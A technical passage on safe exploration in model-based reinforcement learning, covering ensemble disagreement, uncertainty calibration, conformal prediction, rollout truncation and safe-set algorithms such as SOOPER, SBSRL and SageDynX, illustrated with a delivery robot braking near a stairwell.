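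Disagreement is also a better reward than prediction error when outcomes are partly random. A robot rewarded for prediction error could keep braking on a dusty floor forever, because its stopping points always vary a little. With enough data, all five networks converge on the average outcome, so a reward based on disagreement disappears. Sekar and colleagues derive the disagreement formula from information theory, where the expected information gain is the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part due to noise. Because their networks assume a fixed noise level, the expected gain is higher where the predicted means are farther apart.

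Sekar and colleagues tested this approach on 20 simulated control tasks with image input, such as walking and running. The agent first explored for a million steps without any task reward, then learned each task inside its model. It beat the earlier unsupervised methods and came close to Dreamer, which had received task rewards throughout.

A simulated fall does no damage, however, and the formula has no term for danger. The three braking models disagree most at high speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the variance of their predictions grows with the fourth power. The reward for a full stop from 2 m/s is 256 times the reward from 0.5 m/s, no matter how close the stairs are. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) used the same kind of reward for a simulated robot arm with blocks.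 After about 30 training rounds of 2,000 steps each, the arm began to lift the blocks, and later it threw them, sometimes out of its own reach. The researchers had replaced the table with a large plane beforehand so that nothing could fall off, but nobody can make that change to the stairwell in a real building.

### Disagreement as a penalty

The cautious use comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. If its model is wrong about something outside the recordings, no new experience will correct it. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward for each predicted step:

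$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They prove that this makes the model pessimistic, on one condition. Suppose u is never smaller than the model's true one-step error, and suppose an error of that size can change the expected future reward by at most c times as much. Replace the real world with the model one step at a time and add up the changes. The predicted total reward of a policy π then differs from the real total by at most $\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)$, where λ = γc and $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of u along the predicted rollouts. The penalised total is therefore a lower bound on the real one. The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises it satisfies

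$$J_r(\hat\pi, f^*) \ge \max_\pi \left[ J_r(\pi, f^*) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi) \right],$$

with both totals discounted. In words, the agent does nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the model is accurate.

The condition is hard to meet because nobody knows the true error. In practice Yu and colleagues set u to the largest standard deviation that any member predicts, and they say that this choice has no theoretical guarantee. It isn't disagreement at all, since it comes from the members' own noise estimates. They also tried a version that penalises the largest distance between a member's prediction and the ensemble mean. In two simulated tasks, the agent had to do something its recordings did not show, such as jump after watching only running, or walk at an angle of 30 degrees after watching only straight walking. The table gives average total rewards:

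| Penalty | Jumping | Walking at an angle |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between means | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| The model's true error | 3,819 | not available |
| None | −981 | 19 |

Either penalty was far better than none, but the method had limits. The walking agent managed an angle of 45 degrees and failed at 60 and 90.

The choice of λ can decide whether the delivery robot falls. Suppose a fast plan saves 5 seconds and reaches the stairwell at 2 m/s, where the models disagree by 0.29 m. A slow plan saves 2 seconds and arrives at 0.5 m/s, where they disagree by 0.018 m. With λ = 20 per metre, the fast plan scores −0.8 and the slow one 1.6, so the robot drives slowly. With λ = 5, the scores are 3.6 and 1.9, so it takes the fast plan. The robot's choice changes at a λ of about 11, which it can't determine from its recordings.

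### A walking robot trained in its own model

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied the penalty to a real robot, the four-legged ANYmal D. Later versions call the method RWM-U. In its world model, one shared recurrent network, the trunk, processes the last 32 measurements of the robot's motion, covering 0.64 seconds. Five small networks, or heads, each predict the next state from the trunk's output. The penalty u is the spread of their mean predictions. The policy then trains in the model on rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

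Li and colleagues found that the spread closely followed the real prediction error over long rollouts, and concluded that it could serve as a measure of trust for training policies. They also varied λ and found that a value of 1.0 worked. At 0.5 or below, the policy scored well in the model, but outside it the robot collided or failed to walk. At 2.0 or above, the robot often stood still. In simulated tests with a robot arm, a humanoid and the ANYmal, the method beat the alternatives that ignored uncertainty, most clearly at walking.

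The researchers recorded about an hour of real walking, or 180,000 time steps, and trained a policy from those recordings without a physics simulator. The policy walked on the real robot, and they believe this was the first such result using a learned world model and only recorded data. The method's project page at ETH Zurich reports that it performs about as well on hardware as strong methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, and better than those methods once some real data is added.

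During the recording, a competent existing walking policy kept the robot safe, along with a program that rejected any random command that would have taken it outside a rectangle on the floor. The recordings contain no falls or collisions. Li and colleagues credit much of the result to this, because the model only had to be right about a narrow range of good walking, and the penalty kept the new policy within that range. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty can keep a policy near its data, but it doesn't test a robot that has to explore.

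The need to tune λ is a further obstacle to using the method for safe exploration. Weak penalties were identified when the resulting policies crashed. Crashes are harmless in a simulator, but a delivery robot that had to tune λ in the corridor would learn which penalties were too weak by falling.

### Right order, wrong size

An uncertainty estimate can rank predictions, so that the ones with more disagreement tend to have larger errors, and it can also give the size of the errors. Calibration concerns the size. If the errors follow a bell curve and the model is calibrated, about 68 per cent of them fall within one predicted standard deviation and about 95 per cent within two.

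In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026), an independent researcher, tested both on RWM-U. His preprint covers one robot, one gait and one dataset of ten 20-second episodes. He rebuilt the world model from the published descriptions, and also measured the trained model that Li and colleagues had released, using 20 separate stretches of 400 steps. Nobody recorded which data the released model was trained on, so its training data may have included these episodes.

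Over 100 steps, disagreement ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical order. Part of that correlation is easy to achieve, because errors grow with time and a simple step counter would also rank them fairly well. Disagreement ranked errors better than the counter did at every length from 8 steps up.

The spreads were far too small. Only 16 per cent of the errors fell within one standard deviation at one step, and only 4.6 per cent at 100 steps. To reach 68 per cent, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps. In the corridor, a spread 6.6 times too small would turn the 0.29 m into 4 cm. Even the mean plus three standard deviations would then be 0.75 m, and the planner would approve the stop.

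One cause is the shared trunk. All five heads receive only the information that the trunk passes on, so if it discards a detail about the floor, their disagreement can't reflect that detail. Singh found that each ensemble member shared 89 per cent of its parameters with every other member. When he trained whole networks separately instead, the mismatch between error and spread at 100 steps shrank by a factor of 1.8. Those ensembles also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so the improvement may not come from independence alone.

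The averaged inputs explain much of the growth over time. After each step, the released code averages the five predictions and starts every member's next prediction from that average. With the three braking models and steps of 0.1 s, the predicted speeds have a standard deviation of 0.16 m/s after one step. If each model continues from its own prediction, the spread grows to 0.48 m/s after three steps. If all three restart from the average after each step, it stays at 0.16 m/s, even though the error in the average may be growing. Singh notes that the code for training policies uses a single member to move each simulated robot, and he didn't test that version.

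He also found a fault in the noise estimates. Li and colleagues had read the low predicted noise as a sign that the robot's world contained little chance. But the released code draws a random sample from each predicted bell curve and minimises its squared distance from the real outcome. On average that distance is

$$(\mu_k-y)^2 + \sigma_k^2,$$

which is smallest when $\sigma_k$ is zero, however noisy the world is. On artificial data with known noise, this training gave estimates 22 times too low, and the usual loss recovered the right level. The fault doesn't affect RWM-U's penalty, which uses only the spread of the means, but it would mislead a robot that relied on the aleatoric term.

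Singh trained no policies, so his results don't show how the miscalibration affects them. A constant error in scale may do no harm, since a larger λ cancels it, and the ANYmal did walk. Scale errors matter more for a safety margin in metres. They also matter more for guarantees that a policy is safe under every plausible model, because these guarantees often assume that the model's prediction error stays within a stated multiple of the spread.

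### Repairs

The simplest repair is to roll each member out on its own predictions. For the released model, this raised coverage at 100 steps from 4.6 to 33 per cent. Singh tried it on his own ensembles too, using episodes that they had not seen in training:

| Ensemble | Stretches tested | Errors within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Released model, shared trunk | 20 | 33% |
| Five heads, shared trunk | 20 | 42% |
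| Three separate networks | 20 | 48% |
| Five separate networks | 4 | 60% |

All of them fall short of 68 per cent, and the best figure rests on only four stretches from two episodes.

Another option is to measure the shortfall and multiply the ensemble's spread by a factor that corrects it. The factor grows with the length of the forecast, so each length needs its own. Singh fitted the factors for the released model on nine episodes and checked them on the tenth. Coverage within one standard deviation was then within ten percentage points of the ideal 68 per cent at every length. At 100 steps, coverage within two standard deviations was only 84 per cent instead of 95, because very large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. For a robot near a stairwell, the rare large errors matter most. On models Singh trained himself and tested on unseen episodes, the factors worked in only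 72 of 180 comparisons, though average coverage across all 180 was close to the target.

Conformal prediction does this rescaling without assuming a bell curve. Engineers take n calibration episodes and divide each error by the spread the model predicted for it. They sort these ratios and choose the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, called q, where α is the share of misses they accept. The interval for a new episode is the prediction plus or minus q times the spread. It contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α if the new episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them.

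The guarantee requires more calibration episodes when failures must be rarer. Nine are enough for 90 per cent coverage, but 99 per cent requires at least 99, and 99.9 per cent at least 999. Steps within an episode don't count separately because they depend on one another. The guarantee also holds only on average, so if one floor in ten is wet, an interval with 90 per cent coverage can fail on every wet floor and still meet its target. If the planner picks plans because they look good, the stops it makes are no longer exchangeable with ordinary practice stops.

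Engineers can also stop using a prediction once it becomes too uncertain. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an early version, MOReL, which ends a predicted rollout when the ensemble disagrees strongly. Yu and colleagues argued that their softer penalty has an advantage over this cutoff because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. That is reasonable for a simulated runner, but a physical robot that falls down the stairs after a risky step can't return.

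Frauenknecht and colleagues end a rollout if the uncertainty of any single step reaches a threshold $\kappa_1$, or if the sum over all steps so far exceeds a second threshold $\kappa_2$. The second limit ends rollouts in which every step looks acceptable but small errors build up. Their method, Infoprop, also separates the two kinds of variance during the rollout. The common practice of picking a random member for each step mixes the members' differences into the predicted noise, which makes the simulated robot more erratic than the real one. Infoprop instead combines the members into one estimate of the real noise and separately tracks how much information is lost because the members disagree.

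They report that a small one-wheeled robot, the Mini Wheelbot, learned to race this way directly on hardware. After 11 minutes of real data, it clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a model. This is a strong result for learning speed, but it comes from the method's own developers and does not measure how often the robot fell.

A cut-off depends less on calibration than a margin in metres does, because disagreement only has to rank predictions correctly and engineers can set the threshold from the model's own behaviour. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) used this approach to train a world model for the ANYmal in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*. They set the threshold to the typical disagreement two steps ahead at the end of a warm-up phase. After that, they cut practice rollouts short when disagreement exceeded the threshold, but never before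 the fourth step. Training needed about 72 per cent less rollout computation than with a fixed length of 32 steps, and the error over 160 steps was slightly lower, at 0.389 against 0.429 in normalised units.

That threshold saves computation, and setting it wrong wastes some. In the corridor, a wrong threshold could leave the stairs out of the rollout. If a rollout ends 0.5 m before the edge, it contains no fall, so engineers have to decide how to score the missing part. If they score it as neutral, the planner can prefer a plan precisely because its rollout was cut short.

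### When disagreement falls as the error grows

Each of these repairs depends on disagreement rising, at least roughly, with the error. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement can fail to do so in the type of latent model that Dreamer and Plan2Explore use.

The researchers trained Dreamer on four simulated tasks with camera images: swinging up a pole on a cart, hopping, and running with two different bodies. Each task had five training runs of a million steps, and they repeated the experiment with two versions of the latent space. A separate ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent state, and the researchers measured how much the networks' predictions disagreed. From each run, they picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, and made ten 50-step predictions from each state. To measure the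 true error, they decoded the predicted body positions and replayed the same actions in the simulator.

From familiar starting states, the position error grew over the rollout but disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar ones, disagreement began high but quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the position error kept growing. The rollouts drifted towards parts of the latent space that were well covered in training, where the five networks agree. By contrast, when a model that worked directly with positions and speeds started from unfamiliar states, its rollouts became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high.

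In the corridor, the model would start its rollout from a camera image of a wet floor, but after a few steps the predicted floor would look like the dry floors in the training data. All five networks would then predict that the robot stops after 0.34 m. Multiplying their spread by a fixed factor wouldn't help much, because the spread would be close to zero. A cut-off might still catch the high disagreement in the first few steps, but it would miss errors that build up from a familiar start.

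The drift also made the model consistently overestimate rewards, as Berger and colleagues found by comparing predicted and real rewards from 1,000 random starting states per run. This is probably because a trained agent has mostly recorded successful behaviour, so the familiar parts of the latent space are also the rewarding ones. A policy that learns from such rollouts is rewarded for successes that would not happen.

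Berger and colleagues present the drift as an observation, since it rests on two-dimensional pictures of the latent space, and they give most of the other results as curves instead of single numbers. Imperfect decoding could account for some of the position error but can't easily account for its growth, because when the model received a new image at every step, the same decoder stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones. New images limit the problem, but a robot deciding whether to brake needs the prediction before they arrive. The researchers suspect that the cause lies in how these models learn their latent space, and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not remove it.

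## Exploring only where every plausible model says it is safe

A penalty for disagreement makes an uncertain plan less attractive, but a large enough reward can still outweigh it. A stricter rule excludes any policy that would break the safety limit under any model in the plausible set, however large the reward. The plausible set contains every model of the world that the data so far do not rule out.

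In the corridor, the plausible set contains three floors. The robot has 0.8 m in which to stop, so its highest safe speed is $v_{\max} = \sqrt{2\mu g \cdot 0.8\ \mathrm{m}}$:

| Friction μ | Highest speed that still stops within 0.8 m |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.77 m/s |
| 0.4 | 2.51 m/s |
| 0.6 | 3.07 m/s |

A robot that plans with the average friction of 0.4 may approach at 2 m/s, but it will fall if the floor is the slippery one. A robot that must be able to stop on all three floors may drive at no more than 1.77 m/s, which is little more than half the speed that the floor with the best grip would allow.

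The limit can rise, though. Suppose μ is really 0.4, and the robot brakes from 1.5 m/s where it has plenty of room. It would slide 0.57 m if μ were 0.2, but it slides only 0.29 m, a difference too large to be explained by a scatter of a few centimetres. This rules out μ = 0.2, so the limit rises to 2.51 m/s. If μ were really 0.2, the same test would rule out the other two values, and the limit would stay at 1.77 m/s.

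The safe set contains the policies that are safe under every plausible model. The robot runs tests inside this set, and the results rule out some of the models. More policies are then safe under all the models that remain, so the safe set grows.

### Building the plausible set from data

A real robot has to choose among infinitely many possible models instead of three. The usual tool in the theory is a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. For each state s and action a, it gives a best guess $\mu_n(s,a)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(s,a)$ after n episodes of data. (With a subscript, μ is a prediction. Without one, it is still friction.) Wendl and colleagues define the plausible set as

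$$\mathcal{F}_n = \{\, f : |f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(s,a) \ \text{ for all } s, a \,\},$$

and they keep only functions that also passed this test in every earlier episode. The factor $\beta_n$ sets how many standard deviations count as plausible.

A Gaussian process carries information from one situation to another through its kernel, a function k(z, z′) that states how closely the outcomes at z and z′ should resemble each other. After one measurement at $z_1$ with noise variance $\sigma_w^2$, the remaining uncertainty at z is

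$$\sigma_1^2(z) = k(z,z) - \frac{k(z,z_1)^2}{k(z_1,z_1)+\sigma_w^2}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot expects a friction of 0.4 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and its kernel makes the resemblance between two spots fade over about 2 m. It measures 0.4 at one spot, with a measurement error of 0.02. With β = 2, its beliefs become:

| Place | σ | Plausible friction | Speed limit there |
|---|---|---|---|
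| Anywhere, before the test | 0.100 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 1.77 m/s |
| At the test spot | 0.020 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 2.38 m/s |
| 1 m away | 0.050 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 2.17 m/s |
| 4 m away | 0.099 | 0.20 to 0.60 | 1.78 m/s |

A brake test in the garage therefore barely changes the speed limit at the stairs. The kernel also assumes that friction changes gradually across the floor. This assumption fails if there is a puddle half a metre wide, because friction then changes far faster than the kernel allows.

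The choice of β = 2 would be arbitrary in a proof, which needs a factor large enough that the true dynamics stay inside the set in all episodes with probability at least 1 − δ. Vignola and colleagues use

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln\frac{d_x}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Here B limits how far and how abruptly the truth may depart from the first guess, $\gamma_{nT}$ is the most information the robot could have gained from its measurements so far, and $d_x$ is the number of state variables. In the friction example, the starting range of 0.2 to 0.6 corresponds to B = 2. With δ = 0.01, one measurement gives a β of about 5.8. A metre from the test, the interval would then be 0.4 ± 0.29, which is wider than the starting range, so the test would not raise the limit there. The robot would need many more measurements before it could drive faster and keep the guarantee.

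### Pessimism about safety, optimism about information

The plausible set deals with the ignorance of f that the expected cost $J_c(\pi, f)$ leaves out. A policy belongs to the safe set if its worst expected cost stays within the budget d:

$$\mathcal{S}_n = \{\, \pi : \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d \,\}.$$

This is pessimism about safety. Optimism about information means the robot then picks a policy from the safe set that could yield a lot of information under some plausible model. In the corridor, the stopping distances predicted from the three friction values differ more at higher speeds, so the most informative brake test is the fastest one within the limit.

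Rewards alone may not lead the robot to run such a test. If it gets no reward for braking hard, it can deliver parcels at 1.77 m/s for years without finding out that the floor would allow 2.51 m/s.

The approach grew out of safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a machine by trying settings that are very likely to be safe. It has worked on real systems, but Wendl and colleagues note that it typically handles only a few parameters and ignores how one step leads to the next. In 2017, Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues extended it to robots whose actions have lasting consequences. They certified safety with a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that keeps falling as the robot settles into a stable state. Their method had to divide the states into a grid, which becomes impractical with many state variables. As mentioned earlier, it also relied on manual resets at every time step.

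A later algorithm avoids both requirements. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, split learning into two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, the robot ignores its task and picks the safe policy with the highest total uncertainty along its path:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \sigma_{n-1}(s_t, a_t)\rVert\right].$$

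Then it switches to maximising the task reward, still within the safe set. They prove that, with high probability, every episode keeps to the budget and the final policy is nearly the best that the expansion could reach. The number of exploratory episodes in the proof grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length T, so doubling the length can require 64 times as many episodes.

ActSafe, using Gaussian processes, learned to control a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart in ten episodes each without incurring any safety cost. A version that planned with only the mean model broke the safety limits, and so did an earlier exploration method with no safety rule. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either.

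For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of latent models, whose disagreement with each other can fall while their error grows. Networks with random starting weights can't certify that any action is safe, so the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. A delivery robot that makes ten decisions a second would spend about five and a half hours in that phase. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the safety limits much less than three other algorithms, but it still violated them sometimes.

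### SOOPER: exploring with a fallback in reserve

ActSafe can perform badly at its task for the whole first stage. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, learns the task and expands the safe set at the same time. It starts with a fallback policy $\hat\pi$, a cautious way of acting that must be safe under every model in the first plausible set.

Searching the plausible set for the worst model is too hard to do exactly, so SOOPER uses a penalty that is provably at least as pessimistic. It estimates what will happen if the robot takes action a now and follows the fallback policy from then on:

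$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda \lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right].$$

The states come from the mean model $\mu_n$, and the second term adds a charge wherever that model is uncertain. While the robot drives, it also keeps a running total of the cost it has already incurred. At step t it follows the policy it is learning, $\pi_n$, only if

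$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau) + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Otherwise the fallback policy acts. (Other methods that override single actions work differently, and many need no learning at all.)

In the corridor, the fallback policy brakes fully whenever the robot is moving fast near the stairs. The robot approaches at 2 m/s and decides every 0.1 s, so it travels 0.2 m between decisions. On the slippery floor (μ = 0.2), it needs 1.02 m to stop. At 1.3 m from the edge it can keep driving, because it could still stop from 1.1 m. At 1.1 m the fallback policy takes over, because another step would leave only 0.9 m. The robot stops 8 cm before the edge if μ is 0.2, or 59 cm before it if μ is 0.4. In both cases, it has driven faster near the stairs than the fallback policy would have on its own, and it has measured the floor's friction.

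The proof assumes that the fallback policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy from every state, including states the fallback policy would never reach by itself. A fallback policy that engineers have only tested at walking pace may not meet that condition at 2 m/s.

SOOPER trains $\pi_n$ in the learned model and ends a predicted rollout at the step where the fallback policy would take over. It scores the rest of the rollout with a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback policy would earn from there. Suppose a fast plan saves 5 seconds before the handover, but the fallback policy then moves slowly and loses 8 seconds. The plan scores −3, so it ranks below a slower plan that saves 2 seconds without a handover. Because unsafe plans end early, training needs no separate safety constraint and can use ordinary reinforcement learning.

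The training reward also includes a bonus proportional to $\lVert\sigma_n\rVert$, so the uncertainty that counts against an action in the safety check also makes that action more attractive when the robot plans what to learn.

Wendl and colleagues measure learning by cumulative regret, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with the best safe policy $\pi^*$. They prove that

$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*, f^*) - J_r(\bar\pi_n, f^*)\big) \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\right),$$

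where $\bar\pi_n$ is the learned policy together with its fallback and Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would halve the bound on the average loss per episode. Γ grows with the data, however, and the bound shows that the average loss vanishes only if Γ grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. The intuition behind the proof is that the best policy is in fact safe, so the robot interrupts it less often as the model improves.

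The guarantee requires a very large λ:

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma},$$

with $d_S$ state variables, noise of standard deviation σ, and $\bar C$ at least as large as the highest cost of one step. Take γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 5 and $\bar C$ = 1. Then epistemic uncertainty of only a thousandth of the noise adds about 1.5 to the cost of each step, more than the worst real step could cost. With this λ, the robot would hardly ever leave its fallback policy until its model was extremely precise.

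The experiments used neural ensembles, with the members' spread as $\sigma_n$. In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the fallback policy under altered physics and then let SOOPER learn under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five. In each task, it earned about as much reward as the other methods that stayed within the limit, or more.

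They also tested it on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator, and delays in the steering and motion tracking made the real car harder to predict. Over five runs with different random seeds, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the fallback policy and stayed within the cost limit during learning. These results on real hardware are encouraging, but the published curves are averages over the five runs, and a limit on expected cost can permit an occasional collision.

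### SBSRL: a separate limit for every sampled model

A penalty on uncertainty can restrict a robot even where the uncertainty is harmless. At 1.7 m/s, the three braking models' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.21 m, but the longest predicted stopping distance is 0.74 m, so the robot stays clear of the stairs on every floor. A penalty still counts the 0.21 m against the robot, whereas checking each model directly does not.

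Vignola and colleagues make the direct check in Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning, or SBSRL. Before learning starts, the algorithm draws M random functions from the Gaussian process, each a complete guess at how the world behaves. In each episode it then solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi, \mu_n) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi, f_n^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \ \text{ for } m = 1,\dots,M, \quad J_{s_n}(\pi,\mu_n) \ge d_\sigma^n.$$

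The first constraint applies the cost limit to every sampled model $f_n^m$. After each episode, the algorithm clips any part of a sample outside the plausible range to the edge of that range. A sample that started close to the true model stays close, because the true model lies inside the range.

For the guarantee, at least one sample must be within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. If a single draw succeeds with probability p, all M draws fail with probability $(1-p)^M$. Requiring this to be at most δ gives

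$$M \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-p)}, \qquad p = e^{-d_x\left(\frac12 B^2 + \phi(\zeta)\right)},$$

where p is a lower bound on the chance of success and φ(ζ) grows as the required match becomes closer. With B = 2, φ(ζ) = 1 and δ = 0.01, a system with one state variable needs 91 samples. With four state variables it needs about 750,000, since each extra variable multiplies the number by about 20.

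The margin $\Delta_\zeta$ covers the remaining gap between the closest sample and the truth:

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

For 100 steps, four state variables, a cost of at most 1 per step and noise of 1 cm, a margin of 0.1 requires ζ to be 50 nanometres. That makes φ(ζ), and therefore M, far larger than in the example above. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case number of samples can be large, but report that in practice they got safe policies with far fewer samples than their theorem requires.

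The second constraint drives exploration by requiring $J_{s_n}$, the total uncertainty the robot expects to meet along its path, to reach a threshold $d_\sigma^n$. If the highest-reward policy already passes through enough unfamiliar situations, the constraint changes nothing. If no safe policy can reach the threshold, the robot can predict the results of all its safe policies well, and exploration ends. An exploration bonus like SOOPER's has no natural stopping point, and someone has to tune its size.

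With Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode of the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, over five seeds each. A version that applied the limit only to the mean model exceeded it on both tasks, just as the delivery robot goes over the edge when it plans with the average friction. On the pendulum task, SBSRL also found a good policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that only explored for the first three or five episodes.

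On a 60 Hz race car, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with a neural ensemble, which they first trained on recordings of the real car. They set a limit on the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the obstacle. In three runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the ensemble's average estimate of this energy loss lost more energy in collisions during learning. This comparison tests the value of checking each member of the ensemble, but three runs are too few to estimate how often either version fails.

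### Exploring without resets

SOOPER and SBSRL limit the expected cost of an episode and need a reset before the next one. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025), the robot instead learns in one continuous run, and the limit applies to every state it passes through.

They use model predictive control, in which the robot plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out part of the plan and then plans again. Every plan must stay within the limits under all plausible dynamics and all noise up to a known bound, and must end in a known safe region where a simple controller can keep the robot indefinitely. In the corridor, that region could be any position before the stairs with the robot stopped, so each plan would have to let the robot stop in time even if μ = 0.2.

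The plan must also reach a state where the dynamics are still uncertain, according to at least one plausible model. The robot may fail to get there because that model is wrong. But if it ends up far enough from the predicted path, the dynamics must have been uncertain somewhere along the way, and the robot still learns something because it measured them there.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that exploration of this kind stays safe with high probability and ends after a finite number of rounds. Their algorithm SageDynX also gives the robot a task. The robot must always be able to return to the safe region but doesn't have to return, and it stops exploring once the reward it can guarantee is close to the best reward still plausible. In simulated tests with a car and a drone, over ten random seeds, its performance loss from learning was about a tenth that of a method that explored first and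 then pursued the task.

Each planning computation for the simulated car took 32 ms on average. The delivery robot would travel 6 cm in that time at 2 m/s, and a race car controlled at 60 Hz needs a new command every 17 ms, about half that time. The bound on exploration time can grow exponentially with the length of the plan if the stretch factor L is above 1.

A return path is harder to guarantee if the robot's motion is partly random. In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) consider a rover that skids on sand or ice. They add a place to the safe set only if the rover can get there and back without entering an unsafe state, however it skids. They treat the safety of each place as unknown but assume that the rover knows the probabilities of its skids, which the delivery robot does not know.

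### Where the safe set stops growing

The robot can collect data only inside the safe set, so to expand the set it has to infer what happens outside it. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, prove that this requires some assumption of continuity. They assume a known limit on how fast the outcome can change as the state and action change.

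The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, it finds the largest zone of states and actions in which the robot can remain safe forever under every outcome the model still allows. Then it collects data throughout that zone and deletes every predicted outcome, inside or outside the zone, that contradicts the data or the continuity limit. A smaller set of outcomes gives a larger zone, which gives more data. The process ends in an equilibrium, when neither the zone nor the set of outcomes can change further.

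Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know the braking formula but knows that each extra 1 m/s adds at most 1.53 m to its stopping distance. The floor's true μ is 0.4. The robot starts at its safe speed of 1.77 m/s and stops after 0.40 m. It has 0.40 m left over, so it can try 2.03 m/s, where it stops after 0.53 m, and then 2.21 and 2.33 m/s. Its limit approaches the true value of 2.51 m/s in ever smaller steps.

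Now suppose the robot's motor has speed settings only every 0.25 m/s. After a stop from 1.75 m/s, it can try 2 m/s, because the predicted maximum stopping distance of 0.77 m is short enough. At 2 m/s it stops after 0.51 m, so at 2.25 m/s it might need 0.89 m, which is too far. Further tests at the lower settings can't rule that out, so the robot will never learn that 2.25 and 2.5 m/s are both safe on this floor. Yang and colleagues point out that the equilibrium zone can be smaller than the true safe zone for this reason, and that only stronger assumptions about continuity could extend it.

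They report that the algorithm expanded the zone on classic control tasks with no violations and converged within a few rounds. Their analysis assumes that the world is deterministic. Finding the most precise model that the data allow is computationally intractable in general, so their practical version approximates it.

Exploration is also harder when unsafe behaviours lie between safe ones. For example, the corridor might contain a short, steep ramp. Below 0.5 m/s the robot stops harmlessly at the foot of the ramp, and above 1.5 m/s it gets over. In between, it stalls on the slope and tips over backwards. A robot that starts slowly and raises its speed in small steps therefore cannot reach the safe higher speeds without passing through those at which it falls.

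The optimality guarantees for SBSRL and SageDynX therefore compare the final policy only with policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of safe policies. A model with the right physics might predict from slow tests that the fast crossing is safe, and the rule would then allow it, but the theorems do not guarantee this. Yang and colleagues say that exploring a separate region would in practice require restarting inside it. For the ramp, an engineer could supply a second starting policy that has already crossed it safely.

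### What the guarantees require

The methods differ in what they limit, in whether they need resets, and in how much of the evidence comes from theory:

| Source | Limit applies to | New start for each episode | Model in the proof | Evidence with neural ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | expected total cost | yes | Gaussian process | fewer violations in simulation |
| Wendl and colleagues | expected total cost | yes | Gaussian process | limit kept in simulation and on a car |
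| Vignola and colleagues | expected total cost | yes | Gaussian process | limit kept on a car |
| Prajapat and colleagues | every state | no | Gaussian process | main tests use Gaussian processes |
| Yang and colleagues | every state | yes | sets of outcomes, no chance | not part of the theory |

All the proofs assume that the plausible set contains the true dynamics. The spilled drink that lowers μ to 0.1 breaks this assumption, and even at 1.77 m/s the robot then needs 1.6 m to stop. (A robot whose data contradict every model in its set at least has a sign that something is wrong.)

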